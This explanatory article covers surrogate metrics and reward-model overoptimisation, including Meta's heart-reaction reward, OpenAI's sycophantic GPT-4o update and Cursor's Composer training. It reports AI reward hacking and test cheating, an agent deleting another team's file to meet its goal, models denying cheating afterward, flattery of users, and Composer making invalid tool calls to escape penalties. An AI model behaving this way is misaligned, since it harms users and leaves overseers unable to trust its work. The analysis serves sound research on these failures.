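The Google researchers assume that a new test resembles the old ones, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. The workshop's participants generally agreed that a surrogate performs well only among experiments of the same class. A surrogate learned from notification changes could give very misleading forecasts for ranking changes, and one learned from old notification tests may be out of date by the time a team uses it. Sigerson and colleagues suggest grouping experiments by how they affect users, since changes that work through the same mechanism are more likely to have the same relationship between early and late effects.

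Few firms have enough long experiments to test a surrogate properly. To learn a surrogate from experiments alone, an analyst needs at least as many experiments as the surrogate has components, and considerably more for a precise answer. The available experiments are also unrepresentative, because teams tend to stop tests early when they show very large effects, good or bad. A new change with a large effect may therefore lie far outside the range in which anyone has checked the surrogate.

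Teams that pursue the surrogate can also change the class of experiments. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a team that sends a notification every seven days.

Suppose that in past tests, every 1% rise in the number of people active on day 7 went with a 0.5% rise on day 60. Those changes made the product more useful, and people who found it useful in the first week were more likely to still be using it two months later. The new notification raises day-7 activity by 4%, so the surrogate forecasts a 2% rise on day 60. But the extra people opened the app on day 7 because of the notification. The eighth notification arrives on day 56, so if the extra visits come only on notification days, the effect on day 60 is zero. If the notifications also annoy some people enough to delete the app, the effect is negative.

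None of the corrections for noise would prevent this. The estimate of 0.5% may have been right for the earlier changes, and a larger test would only confirm that day-7 activity had gone up.

A broader metric is harder to game in this way. If the firm used average daily activity over two weeks, a 4% rise on days 7 and 14 would raise the average by less than 0.6%. A team could still game this average by sending a notification every day, so the firm would also want to track how many people turn notifications off. It would also want to run a long test the first time a team tries a new way of raising the metric.

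This can happen even if nobody on the team is cynical. If managers reward gains in the day-7 metric, ideas that raise it directly will win more often, and people will propose more of them. In a product team, someone can ask how each idea raises the metric before it launches. Reinforcement learning has no such step. Past A/B tests also offer little evidence about how well a surrogate would predict the long-term outcome under reinforcement learning, because people designed the changes in those tests and usually wanted them to improve the product.

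## Testing whether a reward model stands in for human judgement

A reward model is a surrogate for human judgement. Developers usually test how good a surrogate it is on pairs of answers that people have already compared. The reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score.

Most reward models learn from the same kind of data. In the standard recipe, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) describe in *RewardBench 2*, the difference between two scores determines the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

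$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Scores of 2 and 1 give the first answer a 73% chance of being preferred, and scores of 5 and 1 give it a 98% chance. Accuracy ignores the size of the gap, so scoring a bad answer 0.1 points above a good one counts as the same mistake as scoring it 5 points above.

RewardBench 2 is a harder version of the usual test. Most of its 1,865 prompts have one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25% on those. The best reward model in the 2025 results averaged 84.1% across six areas but scored only 66.3% on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench 2 and the original RewardBench agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for ones they had trained themselves, possibly because some developers had tuned their models to the older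 benchmark.

All these tests have the same weakness as a surrogate learned by comparing users. They show that, among existing answers, higher scores tend to go with human approval. But training changes the answers to raise the score, and the association may no longer hold. The equivalent of learning a surrogate from past experiments is to train a policy on each of many reward models, measure how good the policies are, and check whether the reward models' accuracy predicted policy quality. This requires a training run for each data point.

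### Does accuracy predict the trained policy?

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) built ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model in turn stood in for human judgement as the "gold" standard, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 gold-proxy pairs.

They optimised against each reward model in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, leaving the language model's weights alone. The other method was PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm from the experiments on reward ceilings, without a KL penalty. For each pair, they calculated how much of the possible improvement the proxy had delivered:

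$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

*J* is the average gold score, π₀ is the starting model, and the other two policies come from optimising against the proxy and the gold standard, respectively.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this result was 0.753 for best-of-*n* and 0.610 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce very different policies. On mathematics prompts alone, accuracy correlated at 0.610 with the best-of-*n* result but only 0.145 with the PPO result. Reversing labels at random mostly adds noise, whereas real reward models also have systematic faults, such as a bias towards long answers, so accuracy may predict even less in practice.

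Malik and colleagues ran a larger test with real benchmarks as the outcome. They used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers per prompt from one language model on seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the results on these tasks. They then used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO. The language model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training, and every reasonably good reward model raised that to about 60, whether the reward model had scored 49.8 or 68.5 on RewardBench 2.

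The exceptions were reward models built from a different line of models than the policy, or trained on a different kind of prompt. Some of them had top benchmark scores but barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the finished one. They reported the best saved version from each set of runs, which leaves out any harm from training too long and may partly explain why such different reward models looked equally good.

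Benchmarks that correlate better with training results have appeared since, but the evidence for them is weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. Its ranking of reward models had a correlation of 0.37 with their ranking after PPO, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two other benchmarks. The reported coefficients are all values that a ranking of six reward models can produce, so the comparison may have used only six. If so, about one random ordering in four would score 0.37 or higher.

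### Better judges that train worse policies

Many newer reward models are generative, meaning that a language model reads two answers and writes a verdict. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied them in creative writing, where no program can check the answer. The gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which had more votes. It predicted correctly for about 79% of unseen pairs.

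Researchers trained smaller models as judges to predict a gold model's verdicts. "Thinking" judges wrote out their reasoning first, while "Answer-Only" judges gave only a verdict. Thinking judges were more accurate at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers then trained policies on the judges' choices between pairs of newly written stories. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the gold model rated the policy trained with the less accurate Answer-Only judge as better.

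A more accurate judge can produce a worse policy, as one set of runs shows. With a trained 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge, the policy's gold rating climbed to 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460, while the judge's own rating of the policy kept rising. These are Elo ratings, as in chess, and on the usual scale a gap of 302 points means that the gold model would pick the earlier version's story about 85% of the time. An untrained judge of the same kind and size was only 60.0% accurate, compared with 83.2% for the trained judge, but its policy was rated 542 after the same number of steps. The trained judge was still better for a developer who knew when to stop training, because its policy reached a higher peak.

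The gold model is an Answer-Only judge and was trained the same way as the Answer-Only proxies, so it may make the same errors and overrate the policies trained with those proxies. A small follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive, so the ranking of the two formats is much less certain than the finding that accuracy can mislead.

*R-Align* (2026) suggests that one reason accurate judges fail is that they can reach the right verdict through bad reasoning. In its experiments, a judge's accuracy only weakly predicted the results of training. A score that also checked the judge's reasoning had a correlation of 0.947 with those results on one dataset. Raychev and colleagues rewarded their Thinking judges only for correct verdicts, so the reward did not penalise bad reasoning.

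### Why some errors matter more than others

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, offer a more general explanation. In the simplest case they analyse, training pushes an answer's probability up or down in proportion to

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar{r}\big)$$

where π(*y*) is the answer's current probability and *r̄* is the policy's average reward. An answer that is already common therefore gets a stronger push than a rare one with the same advantage.

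The table uses invented numbers for a policy that can give three answers. It compares training on the true reward with training on a proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre answer zero reward.

| Answer | Probability | True reward | Push | Proxy reward | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.69 | 0 | −0.110 | 0 | −0.007 |
| Mediocre | 0.30 | 0.5 | +0.102 | 0 | −0.003 |
| Excellent | 0.01 | 1 | +0.008 | 1 | +0.010 |

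Under the true reward, the push towards the mediocre answer is 12 times as strong as the push towards the excellent one. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can then stay near mediocre answers for an arbitrarily long time. The faulty proxy fails to rank the mediocre answer above the poor one, so only the excellent answer becomes more likely. This failure helps here, but an accuracy test would count it as an error.

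The proofs cover a simplified policy with a single prompt. In experiments with real language models, Shang and colleagues weighted each ranking error by its expected harm to training. The weighted scores usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. The harm depends on what the policy already tends to write, so a benchmark that gives a reward model the same score regardless of the policy cannot fully capture it.

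### The overoptimisation curve

The rise and fall in Raychev and colleagues' runs follows a pattern that OpenAI researchers first measured carefully in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed more ratings than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of those labels to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold-standard model's score for its answers.

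They measured how far the policy had moved by *d*, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. Two formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient α reflects how quickly optimisation improves the answers, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at *d* = α/2β for best-of-*n* and at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. With best-of-*n*, the gain falls back to zero when *d* is twice its value at the peak.

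The researchers found these formulas by trial and error, but they tested one on new data. They chose the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so policies trained against them could move further before the gold score fell. More data helped too, though proxies of every size were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on the same data four times made no difference to the gold score, while four times as much new data improved it substantially. A larger policy gained less from training than a smaller one, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

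The KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, and its effect was much like stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings.

Later work supports the general shape of the curve but not the idea that one curve fits all reward models. Raychev and colleagues also found that larger Answer-Only judges trained better policies, even when the judge was larger than the policy. In Wen and colleagues' best-of-*n* experiments, the gold score hardly fell when one reward model was the gold standard, but it fell for nearly every proxy when another was, although the accuracies were similar.

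Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy would imply if a proxy's only fault were random, normally distributed noise. In that case, each extra point of proxy score brings a fixed fraction of a point of gold score:

$$\text{fraction} = \sin^2\!\big(\pi\,(\text{accuracy} - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

They solved their equations numerically, but the relationship reduces to this formula, where π is the constant (about 3.14). An accuracy of 75% gives a fraction of 0.5, and 90% gives 0.9. In this benign case of Goodhart's law, the gold score never falls. In experiments it often falls, so real reward models must also make worse kinds of error, and accuracy doesn't measure how many.

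Combining several reward models removes some of those errors. If each has an error variance of σ² and any two errors have a correlation of *c*, the average of *m* reward models has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(c + \frac{1-c}{m}\right)$$

With *c* = 0.5, five reward models reduce the variance by 40%, and adding more cannot reduce it by more than half. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues (2023) found large benefits in a set-up much like OpenAI's, especially from cautious rules such as using the lowest score in the group. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because the members shared some errors that a policy could still exploit.

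### Choosing among a few versions and searching among millions

The main difference from A/B testing is that training searches far more candidates than a launch decision does. Best-of-*n* sampling gives a sense of how selection pressure grows with the number of candidates, because its KL divergence has a simple formula:

$$KL = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The table combines it with the best-of-*n* curve for two invented reward models, both with α = 1. Gold scores start at zero and are in standard deviations.

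| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | Gold score, β = 0.25 | Gold score, β = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 | 1.08 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 0.81 | 1.63 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 | 1.66 |

The two reward models are almost equally useful with three candidates, but with 10,000, one gives twice the benefit of the other, and the weaker one's benefit has already started to fall. A developer who tested them only with three candidates could easily think them interchangeable.

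These figures only illustrate selection pressure. They don't mean that an A/B test with three versions has a KL divergence of 0.43, because designers don't draw product versions at random from a fixed distribution. A KL divergence of 8.21 also doesn't mean the same thing in reinforcement learning. The OpenAI researchers found that reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-*n* for the same improvement, and reached a higher peak.

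Rare errors show most clearly why the number of candidates matters. Suppose one answer in 5,000 contains a trick that earns the highest possible score. A set of three candidates will include such an answer about 0.06% of the time, and a set of 10,000 about 86% of the time. A test set of 1,000 ordinary answers would probably not include one.

Reinforcement learning can also make the trick more common. With 512 answers per step, as in DeepSeek's loop, the trick would appear about once every ten steps. If that answer scores 1 and the other 15 answers to the same question score 0, its advantage is +3.87, more than double the +1.73 for a right answer when 4 of 16 are right. The update makes the trick slightly more probable, so it appears more often and is reinforced again. An A/B test has no such loop, because measuring a metric does not itself produce new versions of the product.

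Shang and colleagues prove that errors on sufficiently improbable answers have a negligible effect on training. However, the probability below which this holds shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so the proof is reassuring mainly for short runs.

### Checking the reward model as the policy changes

The most direct precaution is to repeat the accuracy test during training, with people comparing answers from the current policy. With 500 new comparisons, measured accuracy has a standard error of about two percentage points, which is small enough to notice a fall from 76% to 70%. People also disagree with one another, so the developer should have several people judge some of the pairs and see how far the reward model's accuracy falls below the rate at which people agree.

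Wen and colleagues tested reward models on answers from the language model they were about to optimise. Compared with accuracy on the original benchmark, accuracy on these answers predicted the PPO result slightly better (0.648 against 0.610) and the best-of-*n* result worse (0.644 against 0.753). Matching the starting model is therefore not enough. But the results don't contradict the advice above, because the answers came from the model before training. They leave open how much a developer would learn from answers written later, once the policy has begun to exploit the reward model.

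Which pairs people compare also matters. For PPO, the reward model's accuracy was most predictive when the test set paired top-ranked answers with middling ones. A reward model that separates decent answers from terrible ones may still be unable to guide a policy that no longer writes terrible ones. Collecting more answers per prompt also helped, at least when the extra labels cost nothing.

Developers can use the same human comparisons to train a new reward model. Under the OpenAI formula, splitting a run of total distance *d* into *k* rounds, each with a fresh reward model, raises the final gold score by

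$$\beta\, d \log k$$

With invented values of α = 1, β = 0.4 and *d* = 6, one long run ends at 1.70 and two rounds end at 3.36. The second figure is probably optimistic, because it assumes that each new reward model is as good on the changed policy's answers as the first was on the original ones, and that the distances add up. The new rounds also don't reduce the ordinary noise that α captures.

Human ratings are too slow and imprecise to guide every step. If people prefer the current policy's answer to the original model's 60% of the time, a developer would need about 4,200 comparisons per version to detect a fall to 57% between two saved versions with 80% power. Detecting a fall to 50% would take fewer than 400 per version. It therefore makes sense to track training with a faster held-out evaluator and reserve human ratings for versions where its scores suggest a change.

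The evaluator should differ from the reward model in as many ways as possible. Malik and colleagues' results support using a reward model from the same model lineage as the policy, but an evaluator from that lineage is more likely to share the reward model's mistakes. A different base model, different training data and, where possible, tests that run a program or check a fact would make shared mistakes less likely. The OpenAI experiments could not detect errors that people and the gold model both make, such as approving wrong answers that look right. An AI evaluator trained on human preferences would probably miss them too.

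Training should stop when the evaluator's score levels off or falls over several checks while the reward model's score keeps rising. This is how a developer would find a proxy point during training. A growing gap between the two scores is not enough reason to stop, because even under harmless noise, a reward model with 75% accuracy would show twice the true improvement. In Raychev and colleagues' Thinking run, this stopping rule could have kept the policy near its peak of 803, whereas the judge's own rating gave no reason to stop.

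Picking the best of dozens of saved versions optimises against the evaluator too, so before release the developer should compare the chosen version with the original again, using new prompts and human raters. Rare, serious harms still need separate checks, even with a stopping rule based on averages.

### How much cheating remains

Current models still exploit flawed tests, some much more often than others. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, measures how often 20 models cheat when they carry out computer tasks as agents. Each model's rate is the share of its runs that involve cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios.

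| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports the highest rates and describes one of the failures. An agent assigned to free space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. The agent met the measurable goal but harmed the people it was supposed to help. The margins of error are wide. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also had a rate of 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The order of models with similar rates therefore means little, but the gap between the highest and lowest rates is far too large to be chance.

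Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which makes the tracker a held-out evaluator for the whole industry. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public tests itself. The companies' models differ in many ways besides their rewards, so readers cannot tell from the table which training methods reduce cheating.

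The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts any shortcut that breaks a task's rules or goes beyond its scope as cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from AISI's cybersecurity tests, including 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with 475 runs per model. Most of the models did not admit wrongdoing when asked afterwards, so a developer can't rely on a model's own account of how it passed a test.

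How often agents cheat also depends on what they know about how their work will be judged. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. The rate was 94% among those that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed. After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. A low rate in one set of scenarios therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate in another, especially where agents can see each other's work.

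## Users' reactions as a reward: Meta AI, ChatGPT and Cursor

A developer with a popular product can use its users' reactions to train a model instead of relying on paid labellers and AI judges. Every day, users click a thumbs-up button, keep or delete code the model wrote, complain, or stop using the product. Meta, OpenAI and the code-editor company Cursor have all turned such reactions into training rewards and then A/B tested the resulting models.

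A reward based on users' reactions works only if the score predicts how users will react and their reactions show that the answer helped them. An A/B test can check the first condition within days. At Meta and OpenAI, the first condition seems to have been met, but not the second.

### Meta AI and the heart button

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a message to give it a heart, which the company calls a love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose this signal because it is clearly positive and, at Meta's scale, plentiful. Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, but the researchers collected 100,000 that did. They mixed these with 900,000 that did not and trained a reward model, P[Love], to estimate how likely a message is to get a heart.

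They tested P[Love] on 5,000 later conversations. It scored messages that had received a heart above messages that had not about 85% of the time, and length hardly affected its scores. But it was poor at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones, and it sometimes marked down justified refusals, which people rarely reward with a heart. Filtering the training data barely reduced that bias, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to counteract it.

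They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers, and training reinforced the one with the highest score. All three versions weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and differed only in the weight on love.

| Version | Weight on love | P[Love] score | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Change in hearts, A/B test | Answers with "bye" |
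|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0.0221 | 1.53 | 11.4% | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | 0.0260 | 1.46 | 12.8% | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | 0.0293 | 1.28 | 12.7% | +28% | 2.8% |

Each reward had its own set of prompts, so one reward could not outweigh another in the score for a single answer. But no reward measured whether answers to prompts from the love set were helpful.

Helpfulness and safety both got worse, although the paper's introduction describes them as maintained. Han and colleagues put the loss of helpfulness at 4% and 16%, but these percentages have no clear meaning, because training a reward model on pairs of answers fixes only the differences between scores and leaves the zero point arbitrary. Under the standard formula for such models, people would prefer the higher-scoring answer about 56% of the time when the scores differ by 0.25, and about 52% of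 the time when they differ by 0.07. Safety violations on adversarial prompts rose by more than a percentage point in both trained versions. Han and colleagues did not state in advance how large an increase would be acceptable, so a reader can't tell whether Meta would have accepted this one.

### What the validation covered

The evidence that P[Love] predicts hearts is fairly strong. Ten earlier versions of the chatbot answered the same 10,000 prompts, and their average P[Love] scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts they had produced in A/B tests. With only ten points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, which is still high.

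Meta had not trained any of those ten models directly on love reactions, so the correlation could not show whether the score would remain reliable once training pushed it up. The moderate and aggressive versions provide two data points. In the moderate version, P[Love] rose by 18% and hearts by 9.7% (95% interval 0.7% to 18.7%). In the aggressive version, P[Love] rose by 33% and hearts by 28% (18.7% to 37.4%). Both increases in P[Love] fall within the intervals for hearts, so the score may have somewhat overstated the gains but was not clearly wrong.

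Those intervals are probably too narrow. Han and colleagues randomised users but treated each of the million prompts in a group as independent, even though one user can give many hearts. If correlation between the same user's prompts raised the variance by even 17%, the moderate version's gain would no longer be significant. The aggressive version's gain would remain significant after a much larger increase.

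The evidence that hearts reflect lasting satisfaction is far weaker. Han and colleagues compared new users by their first-day heart ratio, presumably the share of messages to which they gave a heart. A ratio 10 percentage points higher went with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week; for thumbs-up ratings, the figure was 5%. The analysis controlled for how many prompts people sent and how many images they generated, but someone who already likes a chatbot will probably give more hearts and also come back more. Surrogates learned by comparing users usually have this weakness.

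Even if the relationship were causal, the effect on retention here would be very small. A 28% increase from 0.1% of messages adds only 0.028 percentage points. If 10 points raise the odds of staying by 8%, then 0.028 points raise them by about 0.02%. The published A/B results don't include retention, so they don't show whether the trained models kept more or fewer users.

### Needless goodbyes

When the researchers read the trained models' answers, the clearest change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The aggressive version also ended conversations for no reason. In one example, a user typed gibberish several times, and the model said goodbye each time. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

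In the data used to train P[Love], messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. People often give a heart as they leave a conversation that went well. The good conversation leads to both the goodbye and the heart, so adding a goodbye to a bad one doesn't improve it.

The goodbyes were the most visible fault, but they probably explain little of the gain. If goodbye messages kept receiving hearts at twice the average rate, the extra ones in the aggressive version would account for about 2 of the 28 percentage points. Most of the rest probably came from the change in tone, which is harder to count and to classify as good or bad.

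Han and colleagues saw no repetitive goodbyes in the moderate version and judged it the better balance. But the share of its answers containing "bye" had already risen more than 60% of the way from the baseline's level to the aggressive version's. A simple count would have shown the habit growing before it became blatant enough for someone reading samples to notice.

The researchers dealt with this by trying several weights and keeping the weight on the love score low. For future work, they suggest rewarding a high love score only when the helpfulness score is also high, like the condition that stopped models from earning a brevity reward with wrong answers. A model could then earn a reward for saying goodbye when the user was leaving, but not when the user had just said hello.

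### ChatGPT and the thumbs-up button

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that staff test many small training changes separately, then combine them into one model for release. This update combined better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

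Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the model replied that it had potential.

Thumbs ratings favour sycophancy because the person who rates the answer is also the person it flatters. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. A paid labeller comparing two replies to a stranger's business plan has less reason to prefer the one that praises it. Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict thumbs ratings and that this model proved too easy to overoptimise.

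OpenAI checked the update in four ways before releasing it.

| Check | Result | Why it did not stop the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | No launch test measured sycophancy |
| Safety tests | No launch-blocking problem | They dealt mostly with direct harms by malicious users |
| A/B test on a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | It tracked ratings, preferences and usage, all of which flattery can raise |
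| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought the model felt slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the other results |

The A/B test was much less independent of training than it looked, because thumbs ratings were both part of the reward and one of the test's metrics. Better ratings would mainly have shown that training had succeeded in raising them. Ratings can also rise when the product gets worse, and random assignment doesn't correct for that.

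OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Researchers at the company were also studying related problems, but none of that work was part of the launch process yet.

### The decision to launch

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, give a fuller account based on The New York Times' interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many versions of the update and ran A/B tests on the few with the best intelligence and safety scores. Users preferred the answers of one version, called HH internally, and were more likely to come back to it every day. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to validate people and keep them talking. The team started a discussion about sycophancy on the company's internal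 chat, but the company gave more weight to the metrics.

Daily return is usually a more credible metric than thumbs ratings, since people tend to come back to products they find useful. Here, HH did better on both. OpenAI could have removed thumbs ratings from both the reward and the test and still have chosen HH based on daily return.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained immediately, and by Sunday the company had decided to withdraw it. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

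That previous version, GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made the model too flattering, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because going back to an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. A sycophancy test that only compared HH with GG would have missed any flattery they shared. If a firm compares each release only with the last one, its model can change a lot over several releases without failing a test, so the firm also needs to compare releases with an older version or a fixed standard.

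In its first statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The longer account on 2 May announced new launch rules:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch.
- Testers' judgement or a rough measurement is enough to block one, even if the A/B results look good.
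- Tests for sycophancy become part of the launch process.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who have agreed to give feedback.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

The second rule will be the hardest to keep. Lambert estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before a release, and points out that researchers tend to trust what they can measure over a feeling that something is wrong. New models often feel strange at first, and a company that blocked every model that felt strange would release very little.

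A company can measure the behavior that testers complain about. If testers say a model praises bad ideas, staff could write 500 prompts that each describe a bad idea and count how often the old and new models endorse it. This would take far less time than withdrawing a model and explaining why. A rise from 10% to 20% would be more than four standard errors, so even this small test would be enough to detect it.

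Lambert argues that the episode was an error, not a deliberate attempt to keep people hooked, and reports that the people who train model behaviour at leading companies were not thinking about retention. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure for ChatGPT by then. Both accounts can be right. The staff who design rewards may have no interest in engagement, but if managers choose among the finished models partly by engagement, the company will still end up with models that increase it. The pressure continued in October 2025, when the head of ChatGPT circulated goals that included a 5% rise in daily active users by the end of the year.

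### Sycophancy tests since 2025

Besides adding a test, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a training reward, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of conversations, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

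The A/B figures are more convincing than the fixed test because they come from new conversations with real users. But if the same grader supplied the training reward and the test scores, GPT-5 may have learned to flatter people in ways the grader misses, and neither result would reflect it. The figures are also relative to GPT-4o, which had a history of flattery, so they do not show how often GPT-5 still gives sycophantic answers.

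Later work has covered related harms. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update made with help from more than 170 mental health experts cut unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65–80%. The company also created a test for emotional reliance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a version of this test for users under 18, on which the new model did better than its predecessor. In October 2026, PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* said OpenAI was putting more emphasis on getting ChatGPT to contradict users when it should, so the company evidently does not consider the problem solved.

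OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a newer check in which staff take recent conversations, delete the old model's last answer and have the new model write a replacement. An AI grader then counts how often the replacements show each kind of misbehaviour, so the check doesn't involve asking users what they like. This gives a forecast that the company can compare with real conversations after release. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

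Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, report that the method did best when a new model's behaviour changed. Among 13 cases where the rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly in 12, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour in one release, though, it was no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change, and its worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

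A grader could also score the replayed answers for flattery. No user sees these answers, so users' approval could not hide the problem. But the simulation covers only one answer at a time, so it could miss a model that seems reasonable in each reply while gradually encouraging someone's bad idea over a long conversation.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor's coding model, Composer, reads and edits the files in a programmer's project and runs commands. Most of its training happens in simulated projects, where the programmer is the hardest part to simulate. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a way to train on real sessions instead.

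Each cycle starts with a version of Composer that programmers are already using. Cursor collects billions of tokens from their sessions, converts their reactions into rewards and updates the model's weights. It then tests the new version on a set of benchmarks and other checks, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so the rewards describe the behaviour of the current model or one very close to it. Training on older sessions would make overoptimisation more likely.

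In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the measure of edits that stayed in the project rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and the delay before an answer fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. Faster answers might explain some of the fall in dissatisfied messages, so the figures don't show how much better the code became.

A code edit that a user keeps is still better evidence of quality than a heart reaction. Programmers can run the code, and those who keep it usually have some reason to think it works. The signal is imperfect, since a bad edit can stay in a project for months before anyone notices.

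### Two ways around the reward

The first fault came from how Cursor handled missing data. Composer calls tools to do things such as read a file, and training originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Suppose success earns 1 point, failure loses 1 point and a task has a 20% chance of success. A real attempt then scores −0.6 on average, while an invalid call scores 0 because the example is discarded. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

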